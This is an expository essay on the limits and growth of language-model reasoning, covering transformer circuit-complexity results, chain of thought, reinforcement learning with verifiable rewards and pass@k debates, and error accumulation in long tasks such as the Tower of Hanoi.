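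Theorists make this precise by comparing a pass to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn some bits into one bit. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that must act one after another. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the input length. The gates may compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1. Even with these limits, TC0 includes multiplying long numbers and adding many of them together.

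In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal start from their earlier proof that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC0, even if its numerical precision increases slightly as the input grows. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without written steps still tend to place them in TC0.

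Theorists usually show that a problem is beyond one pass by comparing TC0 with a class called NC1. Each gate in an NC1 circuit has at most two inputs, but the circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains problems that TC0 does not, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were equal, many impossibility results for transformers would fail.

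A stricter model of the hardware avoids this assumption for some problems. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that if a transformer rounds every intermediate sum to a fixed number of bits, one pass stays inside a smaller class, AC0, which has no MAJORITY gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd number of ones.

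### Five cups and a long list of swaps

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row and a model reads a list of swaps. It then has to say which cup is in a certain place at the end. If the list is "swap places 1 and 2, swap places 2 and 5, swap places 3 and 4", the row changes like this:

ABCDE → BACDE → BECDA → BEDCA

A model that writes down each row needs only the latest row and the next instruction to write the following one. Five cups can stand in 120 orders and there are ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every step. The same small calculation works for a list of instructions of any length.

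A model that must answer in one pass has to combine the whole list of swaps inside its layers. Instead of going through them one at a time, it could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, which is why the problem belongs to NC1. But the model has a fixed number of layers, while the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

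Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, so solving it within TC0 would make the two classes equal. If the classes differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a feasible width must fail once the list is long enough. The proof doesn't establish how long that is, and a deep model may handle quite long lists.

How hard the puzzle is depends on its details. If the model only has to add up numbers and give the remainder after dividing by seven, the order of the numbers does not matter and a shallow circuit is enough. Shallow circuits can also track four cups or fewer.

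Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the five-object problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the same as guessing one of five. With the intermediate orders written out, the models solved the problem. To test whether the written orders helped only by providing more information during training, the researchers trained another version to predict every intermediate order but did not let it read its own predictions back. It still could not do the task well, so the advantage came from being able to reuse each result.

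### What each written step adds

Each token a model writes is fed back into its first layer, so the next pass can start from a result that the last pass needed every layer to reach. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as making the model's effective depth grow with the number of tokens it writes.

They applied the idea to two school tasks: evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a set of linear equations. To keep the numbers manageable, they used arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, like hours on a clock. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can give the answers directly for all problem lengths unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length. But a transformer with five layers can do the arithmetic if it writes out each simplification,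 and one with four layers can solve the equations step by step. Neither has to become larger for longer problems. They point out that a transformer already does a great deal of calculation in one pass, but it does most of it in parallel, and these tasks need results that build on one another.

Li and colleagues prove a more general result, that a transformer of constant depth can imitate any circuit with T gates if it writes T steps. The model writes the output of one gate at a time, looking up earlier outputs when it needs them. This construction also explains why the experiment with dots failed. A dot carries no intermediate result, so the model has nothing new to build on in the next pass.

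The number of written steps also affects what a transformer can do. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how, for step counts that grow at different rates with the input length, n. The limits in the first rows of the table rely on unproven assumptions like the one about TC0 and NC1.

| Written steps | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
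| About log n | 10 | At most slightly more than with none |
| About n | 1,000 | Follow any system with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Depends on the polynomial | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A handful of steps adds so little because a shallow circuit can check all the possible texts at once. If the model writes ten tokens and each can be only 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible texts. The circuit can check them all and keep the one in which each token is what the model would have written. With 1,000 tokens, there are far too many possible texts for this.

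Gai and colleagues proved their limit on this route problem for a model with a short chain of reasoning. With enough written steps, a model can in principle search the network by itself.

### A limit belongs to a way of using a model

Assuming that the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that has to answer at once cannot reliably track five objects through an arbitrarily long list of shuffles, however many weights it has. A model with the same number of layers does not have this limit if it can write down its working. A theorist who said in 2021 that transformers would never do this task would therefore have been right only about models that have to answer at once. Anyone who calls a limit fundamental should say which setup they mean, including how many passes the model gets and whether it can write anything down.

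This supports the unhobbling view, but the theorems explain less of the 2022 results than they seem to. They concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas a school word problem has only a few steps. On one of Kojima and colleagues' tasks, tracking three shuffled objects, written steps raised accuracy from 31.3%, about chance, to 52.4%. Shallow circuits can handle three objects, so in principle a single pass would have been enough. The models had probably not learned to do it that way. Their training data included many solutions in which people work through a problem line by line, and the new prompts let them do the same.

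### What written steps leave unsolved

A defender of the bottleneck view can accept all of this mathematics, because a proof that some setting of the weights would solve a problem does not show that training will find it. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their upper limits restrict what a transformer can learn, but that their positive results do not imply it will learn to use written steps well. The positive results also use an idealised transformer, with small changes to how it combines information.

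Feng and colleagues needed only a five-layer model for arithmetic of any length, yet the small models of 2022, with billions of weights, got worse at word problems when they wrote out their steps. Wei and colleagues examined 45 mistakes by the 62-billion-weight PaLM. In 20 the model had misunderstood the problem, in 18 it had left out a step, and 7 were other errors. The largest PaLM corrected many of the 45. Writing out steps let a model use what it understood, but the smaller models did not understand enough. Larger models usually also get more training, so size alone may not explain the improvement.

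The small transformers that succeeded in experiments also had help, since both Feng and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained their models on complete solutions. The models learned these well, and Feng and colleagues' models could even solve problems longer than any they had trained on. But a person had already decided what the model should write at each step. For most real work, nobody has a list of the right steps, which is one reason developers later turned to reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

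Small models could learn to reason step by step, though the ability was not already latent in them, and later training has supplied much of it. Gai and colleagues trained a small model on records of longer reasoning, and it could solve some competition mathematics even though it was smaller than several of the models that failed at school word problems in 2022. The size needed in 2022 was evidently not a fixed minimum.

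Recent theory has focused more on how many written steps a transformer needs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* describes work that calculates the minimum for various natural problems. If a developer or user caps the length of the reasoning below that minimum, the model cannot solve the problem in general, however well it has learned the method. Even when enough steps are allowed, they may take too much computation. Using a million passes through a large model to check whether a route exists is wasteful when an ordinary program can do it almost instantly. Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether fewer steps would be enough for that problem. The theorems also assume that the model gets every step right, but a longer chain gives it more chances to make a mistake.

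The steps need not be in words. The 2025 paper *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* looks at transformers that feed their internal results back through the same layers instead of writing tokens. It reports earlier proofs that these looped models can do any fixed, non-random calculation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. When the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the input length, looped models can do strictly more. A single pass lacks repetition, and writing is one way to provide it. But a looped model is a different design, so a developer has to train it and cannot get the benefit by changing an existing model's prompt.

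More steps also do not help much if the model is following the wrong plan, as the agents in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* often were. They do not give a model lasting knowledge either. It may work out an office's unusual filing system over several pages of reasoning, but it will have to start again in the next session unless someone saves those pages.

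## Reinforcement learning and whether it teaches new skills

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model find its own steps of reasoning, because a program checks only the result. OpenAI used it for o1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for R1. The method has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about what a model gains from it. It may mostly make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, which would make it an expensive form of unhobbling. If it can also add skills that the base model lacked, developers can use it to fill gaps that pretraining leaves, at least where a program can check the work.

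### How the training works

The model writes several attempts at each training problem, with some randomness so that they differ. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The updated model writes the next round of attempts.

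The standard version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. An attempt's advantage determines how strongly the program raises or lowers the probability of its tokens. If all eight attempts fail, they have the same reward, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

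### Counting attempts

To find out whether a trained model can do something new, researchers usually compare it with its base model on pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. With one attempt each, the trained model looks far more capable. But with 256 attempts, the base model's chance of solving it at least once is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, and the trained model's is almost 100%. On this problem, the training may have only made the model more reliable.

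Researchers do not know p, so they draw a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts would contain at least one correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 3, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain no correct attempt. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Using the observed success rate of 20% in the simpler formula would give 49%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

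The measure becomes less informative as k grows. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts needs about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of one success. No user could use such an ability, so calling it latent means little. Reinforcement learning could hardly use it either, because with eight attempts per visit, the model would need about 125,000 visits to the problem to expect one success. At a 2% success rate, by contrast, about one visit in seven produces a success to reinforce.

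Guessing also inflates the score. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random would be right 0.1% of the time, and would pass 63% of the problems at k = 1,000. A model that can rule out implausible answers would do better without solving anything.

### Base models that catch up

The current dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and several models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion weights. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples.

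The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. One of the stronger trained models led its base model by almost 30 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but fell behind with more attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate for a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell steadily. The trained model had become more reliable on some problems but could no longer solve others.

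Guessing could explain these results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, the base model had solved 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, this was true for five out of six. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests.

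They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Part of their evidence is weak, because they checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions on only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions per problem from each model. The pass@k curves are much stronger evidence, since they cover several model families and many tests.

Defenders of both views can use this result. It supports Aschenbrenner's premise that models learn more in pretraining than they show, and it suggests that training has yet to bring out much of that ability. With each of six training algorithms, the trained model scored more than 40 points lower on one attempt than the base model did with 256 attempts. But if reinforcement learning only redistributes what a model learned in pretraining, more reinforcement learning will not give the model an ability it lacks.

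The ceiling did not apply to every kind of training. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-weight model that had learned from solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It clearly beat its base model at every value of k, so a model of that size could learn the skill from a better model's examples.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, a stricter score that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The estimator is the same, except that c counts only these attempts.

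They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models produced too much reasoning for people to read, so a separate 8-billion-weight model judged each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter score the trained model stayed ahead at every value of k on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because its questions appeared after the base model's training data ended.

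The trained model's advantage was small on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test, and on another competition set, because the base model soon found properly reasoned solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, possibly because its training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof of why checking only the answers can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with correct reasoning. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

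correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Whenever α is larger than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes correct reasoning more common. For example, if α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and p is 0.2, they are about +1.5 and −0.4. But the proof assumes that some attempts already contain correct reasoning. It explains how training makes those attempts more frequent, which Yue and colleagues could accept, but it does not show that training can produce reasoning that never occurred before.

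The case that reinforcement learning teaches new skills therefore rests on the AIME results, where even 1,024 attempts by the base model did not close the gap. Those results come from one pair of models and rely on an automatic judge that can make mistakes, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. Guessing also cannot explain the programming results of Yue and colleagues, but the evidence on programming conflicts. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a model called AceReason-Nemotron kept its lead over its base model on a programming test.

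### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's most likely solutions more likely, a different way of choosing tokens should achieve the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* with a method called power sampling. It raises the probability of every complete answer to a power (the fourth, in their experiments), so that likely answers become more likely relative to unlikely ones.

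A more familiar method, low-temperature sampling, applies the power to one token at a time, which can lead the model away from the most likely answer. Suppose a solution can begin with A or B. A has one continuation, and the complete answer has a probability of 40%. B has three, each giving a complete answer with a probability of 20%. Ordinary sampling begins with B 60% of the time. Using the second power for simplicity, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4² and B by 0.6², so it begins with B 69% of the time. Power sampling weights A by 0.4² and B by 3 × 0.2². It begins with A 57% of the time because A leads to the single most likely answer.

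Nobody can list every possible answer to a real problem, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based largely on the probability the model assigns to each version. It repeats this process as the answer grows. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with one final answer per problem.

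| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, lowering the temperature alone recovered about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and power sampling recovered almost nine tenths. Power sampling also kept the base model's success rate at large k, which reinforcement learning did not. Power sampling's advantage over reinforcement learning looks even larger on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, but reinforcement learning was easy to beat there because it had hardly improved the model's mathematics and had made its programming worse.

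Power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy, so the extra computation may not be a lasting obstacle.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling with two sizes of Qwen3 on AIME problems, which are harder, but found no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. More answers ended in repetition or never reached a conclusion, so a very probable text is evidently not always a good solution.

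They then asked which of the trained model's choices made the difference. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The trained model supplied the token wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, and the base model wrote the rest.

| What wrote the answer | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
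| The same, with the base model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the gain, and a single opening word, "Alright", recovered 35%. The trained model usually began with this word, which seems to have steered the base model towards a more careful style. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which the trained model often used before checking its work, did not reproduce the rest of the gain.

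The base model could therefore do most of the reasoning once the trained model had made a few decisions for it. The share of borrowed tokens understates their effect, because each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards, and the answers became almost twice as long. The method also needs the trained model at every step, so it does not show how to get the improvement without training. Reinforcement learning had taught the model what to write at certain points, which neither power sampling nor the base model's own preferences could supply.

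The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. It kept some of the base model's variety, which reinforcement learning had reduced.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model needed correct rewards by replacing them with worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and evaluated it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

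| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about how to solve a problem, so the ability behind that gain must have come from pretraining. Part of that ability seems to have been a habit of writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. Before training, about 65% of the model's answers included such code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the faulty rewards, about 90% or more of its answers included code.

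A later version of the paper explains how random rewards could strengthen a habit. GRPO limits, or clips, how far one round of updates can usefully change a token's probability, typically to about 20% up or down. If a token already has a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. The limit therefore restricts only decreases, so random updates in both directions make the token more likely on balance. Shao and colleagues argue that this clipping bias amplifies whatever a model already tends to do.

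The same rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and made some of them worse. OLMo improved significantly only with correct rewards. Even for Qwen, the faulty rewards changed AIME 2025 scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards clearly worked better.

The Qwen result has rival explanations. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen had probably seen many of them before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training made Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that the questions used for training do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but Qwen may still have seen the test questions.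 *Checking the Checkers*, which calls the question open, also gives the explanation that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards.

A recent experiment gives some support to the last explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on "questions" made of random tokens, with rewards assigned by coin toss. When training included an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on a separate test rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on random tokens without the instruction gave a very different result. The model cannot have memorised answers to random tokens, though some of the gain may come only from better answer formatting.

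These results make small gains from reinforcement learning hard to interpret. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its well-prompted base model before anyone claims its reasoning has improved. Qwen2.5-Math is especially sensitive to prompts, since Shao and colleagues found that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise its score considerably before training.

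### Combining known skills

When researchers use public mathematics tests, they can rarely know what a base model has already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing a task. The model first learned, through ordinary next-token training, a set of functions that change a string of letters. For instance, if f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, f turns "cat" into "tac" and g turns "tac" into "ttaacc". They then tested whether the model could work out a combination it had never practised, such as g(f("cat")).

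Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. After reinforcement learning on simple combinations, it could handle new pairs and chains of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task without practice in combining that task's operations, as long as the model already knew each operation. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

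This is better evidence of a new skill than the AIME comparisons, because the researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand. Yuan and colleagues think earlier studies missed the effect because they used tasks that the base model could already solve given enough attempts, so it had little new to learn. Their result fits Aschenbrenner's view that models have the components of longer work and need a little training to combine them.

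Other experiments suggest that models need practice at combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each one, but usually failed at problems that needed two together. Yuan and colleagues also found that practising skills separately was not enough. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Training on the joined problems raised average scores on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-weight model, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-weight model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

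*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. It tested models on chains of three to five small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal if the model had earlier seen worked examples of two-part chains, and not at all if it had seen only single problems. The length of the chains may explain why the two papers disagree. A model that has never combined anything may get a pair right by chance, but it will hardly ever get through five parts, so there is almost no success to reinforce.

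Even the successful cases have uneven results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. Reinforcement learning helped the model solve puzzles with more numbers than it had practised on and puzzles that needed new arrangements of the calculation. But the model learned expressions that divide the work evenly earlier than long nested ones, and it stayed weak on those nested mostly on the right.

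Combining known operations is also easier than finding a new kind of solution. On the *OMEGA* problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero after training in most settings. Reinforcement learning can evidently combine skills a model already has into new ones, but these experiments provide little evidence that it can teach a component skill that the model lacks.

### Whether longer training changes the answer

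The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found may apply only to short training runs. They left open whether larger-scale reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model. In the 2025 study ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged training does expand what models can solve. As Wen and colleagues describe it, Liu's group saw new patterns of reasoning appear but also acknowledged some loss on pass@k. Liu's group suspected that earlier experiments had stopped before the model could explore properly, and had often used a single subject such as mathematics.

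More training cannot help with a problem that the model never solves, unless practice on other problems brings it within reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems just beyond a model's ability most need new reasoning but provide no successful attempts to learn from. It proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, and claims that this can take a model past its base model's limit. The two-part examples in *Select and Improve* had a similar effect. In both cases someone other than the model provides the help it needs to start solving harder problems, and a defender of the bottleneck view would say that this need for help is what the dispute is about.

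Reinforcement learning is expensive, so most published studies use models with 32 billion weights or fewer. Their findings may not generalize well to the largest commercial models, which start from stronger base models and get far more reinforcement learning.

A different argument is that reinforcement learning gives a model little information per token when attempts are long. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares it with pretraining, where each step can teach at most about 16 bits, the information needed to choose one token out of about 100,000. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits late in pretraining, because the model already predicts most tokens fairly well. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before the checker reports success or failure, which provides at most one bit, or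 less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that need a million tokens, it is less than a millionth of a bit per token.

An attempt yields a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 2%, it yields about 0.14 bits.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may use the information from one kind of training better than from the other. Bits also differ in value, since learning whether a solution worked is much more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Developers can sometimes get more information from an attempt by rewarding partial success. A weak signal doesn't rule out great skill, and DeepMind's Go programs, which Ord himself cites, became superhuman through reinforcement learning, though only at a single game.

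His estimate fits the evidence that reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model uses what it knows. Donoway and colleagues found that a few bits of information may be enough to draw out an existing skill, so reinforcement learning could have large effects even if it supplies information slowly. Learning a large body of new knowledge from success and failure alone would take far longer.

Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce narrower improvements than pretraining did. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, and each new model gained abilities its developers had not planned. Reinforcement learning improves models at the tasks developers select, and for long tasks developers also need practice environments they can reset and run many times. If he is right, high scores on the selected tasks will predict a model's performance on everything else less well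 than they once did.

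## Long tasks and the accumulation of errors

Reinforcement learning has produced models that can write tens of thousands of tokens on a single problem, and developers now give them tasks that take a person hours. Even a low error rate can ruin a task with many steps. Reliability may be one of the missing abilities on the bottleneck view, while on the unhobbling view better checking or further training should reduce errors.

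### Four puzzles from Apple

In June 2025, Apple researchers claimed in a widely discussed paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), that reasoning models break down as problems get longer. They tested the models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third. It moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
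- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding or jumping. With N of each colour this takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles the models without reasoning did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to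 collapse at seven or eight disks.

Two other results seemed to show a problem worse than carelessness. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although most of their token budget was unused. And when Shojaee and colleagues put a complete solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

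### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. His clearest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the researchers had marked models as failing puzzles that could not be solved. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases. Their result for the smaller puzzles stands, since most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

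Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger puzzles, but the token limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models were cutting their answers short on purpose. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That may explain some incomplete lists but not the wrong moves, the first of which typically came around move 40 with eight disks.

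His last test asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he could afford only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself. The two experiments measure different abilities, because a model can know a method well enough to program it and still make mistakes when it applies the method by hand hundreds of times. Writing a program is the better way to solve the puzzle, but much ordinary work cannot be reduced to a few lines of code.

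Even if these replies are correct, a narrower claim still holds: the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure within one answer. If every move has the same small chance of error and one error spoils the attempt, success falls steeply as disks are added. A steep fall therefore need not mean that the models' reasoning suddenly failed at a certain size.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors at 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% accuracy per move |
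|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token. Its accuracy still collapsed, and slightly earlier on the Tower of Hanoi, so random token choices were not the main cause. But a model can make mistakes without any randomness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides better evidence against a constant error rate, because it made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. It also failed after about four moves of River Crossing. The researchers suspected that the models had seen few examples of larger versions of that puzzle because they are rare on the internet.

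### A million moves

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error per 1,000 moves would make about 1,049 errors along the way. Its chance of making none is

0.999^1,048,575 ≈ 2 × 10^−456

which is zero for any practical purpose. Even one error per million moves would give only a 35% chance of a perfect solution.

Asking the model several times at each move changes the result dramatically. Suppose that a program takes the majority of three answers and that errors are independent. With an error rate of e = 0.001, the majority is wrong when at least two of the three answers are:

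3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.000003

With three votes per move, the error rate is three per million moves, which still leaves only about a 4% chance of finishing without an error. With five votes, at least three must be wrong to cause an error. That happens about once in 100 million moves, so the chance of a perfect solution rises to about 99%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) put this idea into practice in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, whose error rate per move was low enough for voting to work. Their harness, MAKER, calls the model separately for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next call.

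MAKER keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, which is the worst case, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the whole task succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a far longer task needs few extra votes per move. In the actual run, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves needed the minimum number of votes, though one needed 18 rounds.

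Voting depends on splitting up the task. If each call had to produce 50 moves, two answers would match only when all 50 agreed, and the computation needed to reach a clear majority would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call. Short calls also keep earlier mistakes out of the model's input. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, describes the same one-move-at-a-time method as a way to eliminate errors that accumulate through the context.

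Meyerson and colleagues handled much of what makes the puzzle hard as a long task. They chose the steps and wrote the strategy into the prompt, and their software carried the position forward and discarded suspicious answers. The model applied a known rule to the position it was given. They set it up this way to separate executing a plan from the insight needed to make one. They also report that models most often suggest this same strategy when they aren't given one, so the models could probably have come up with the plan themselves.

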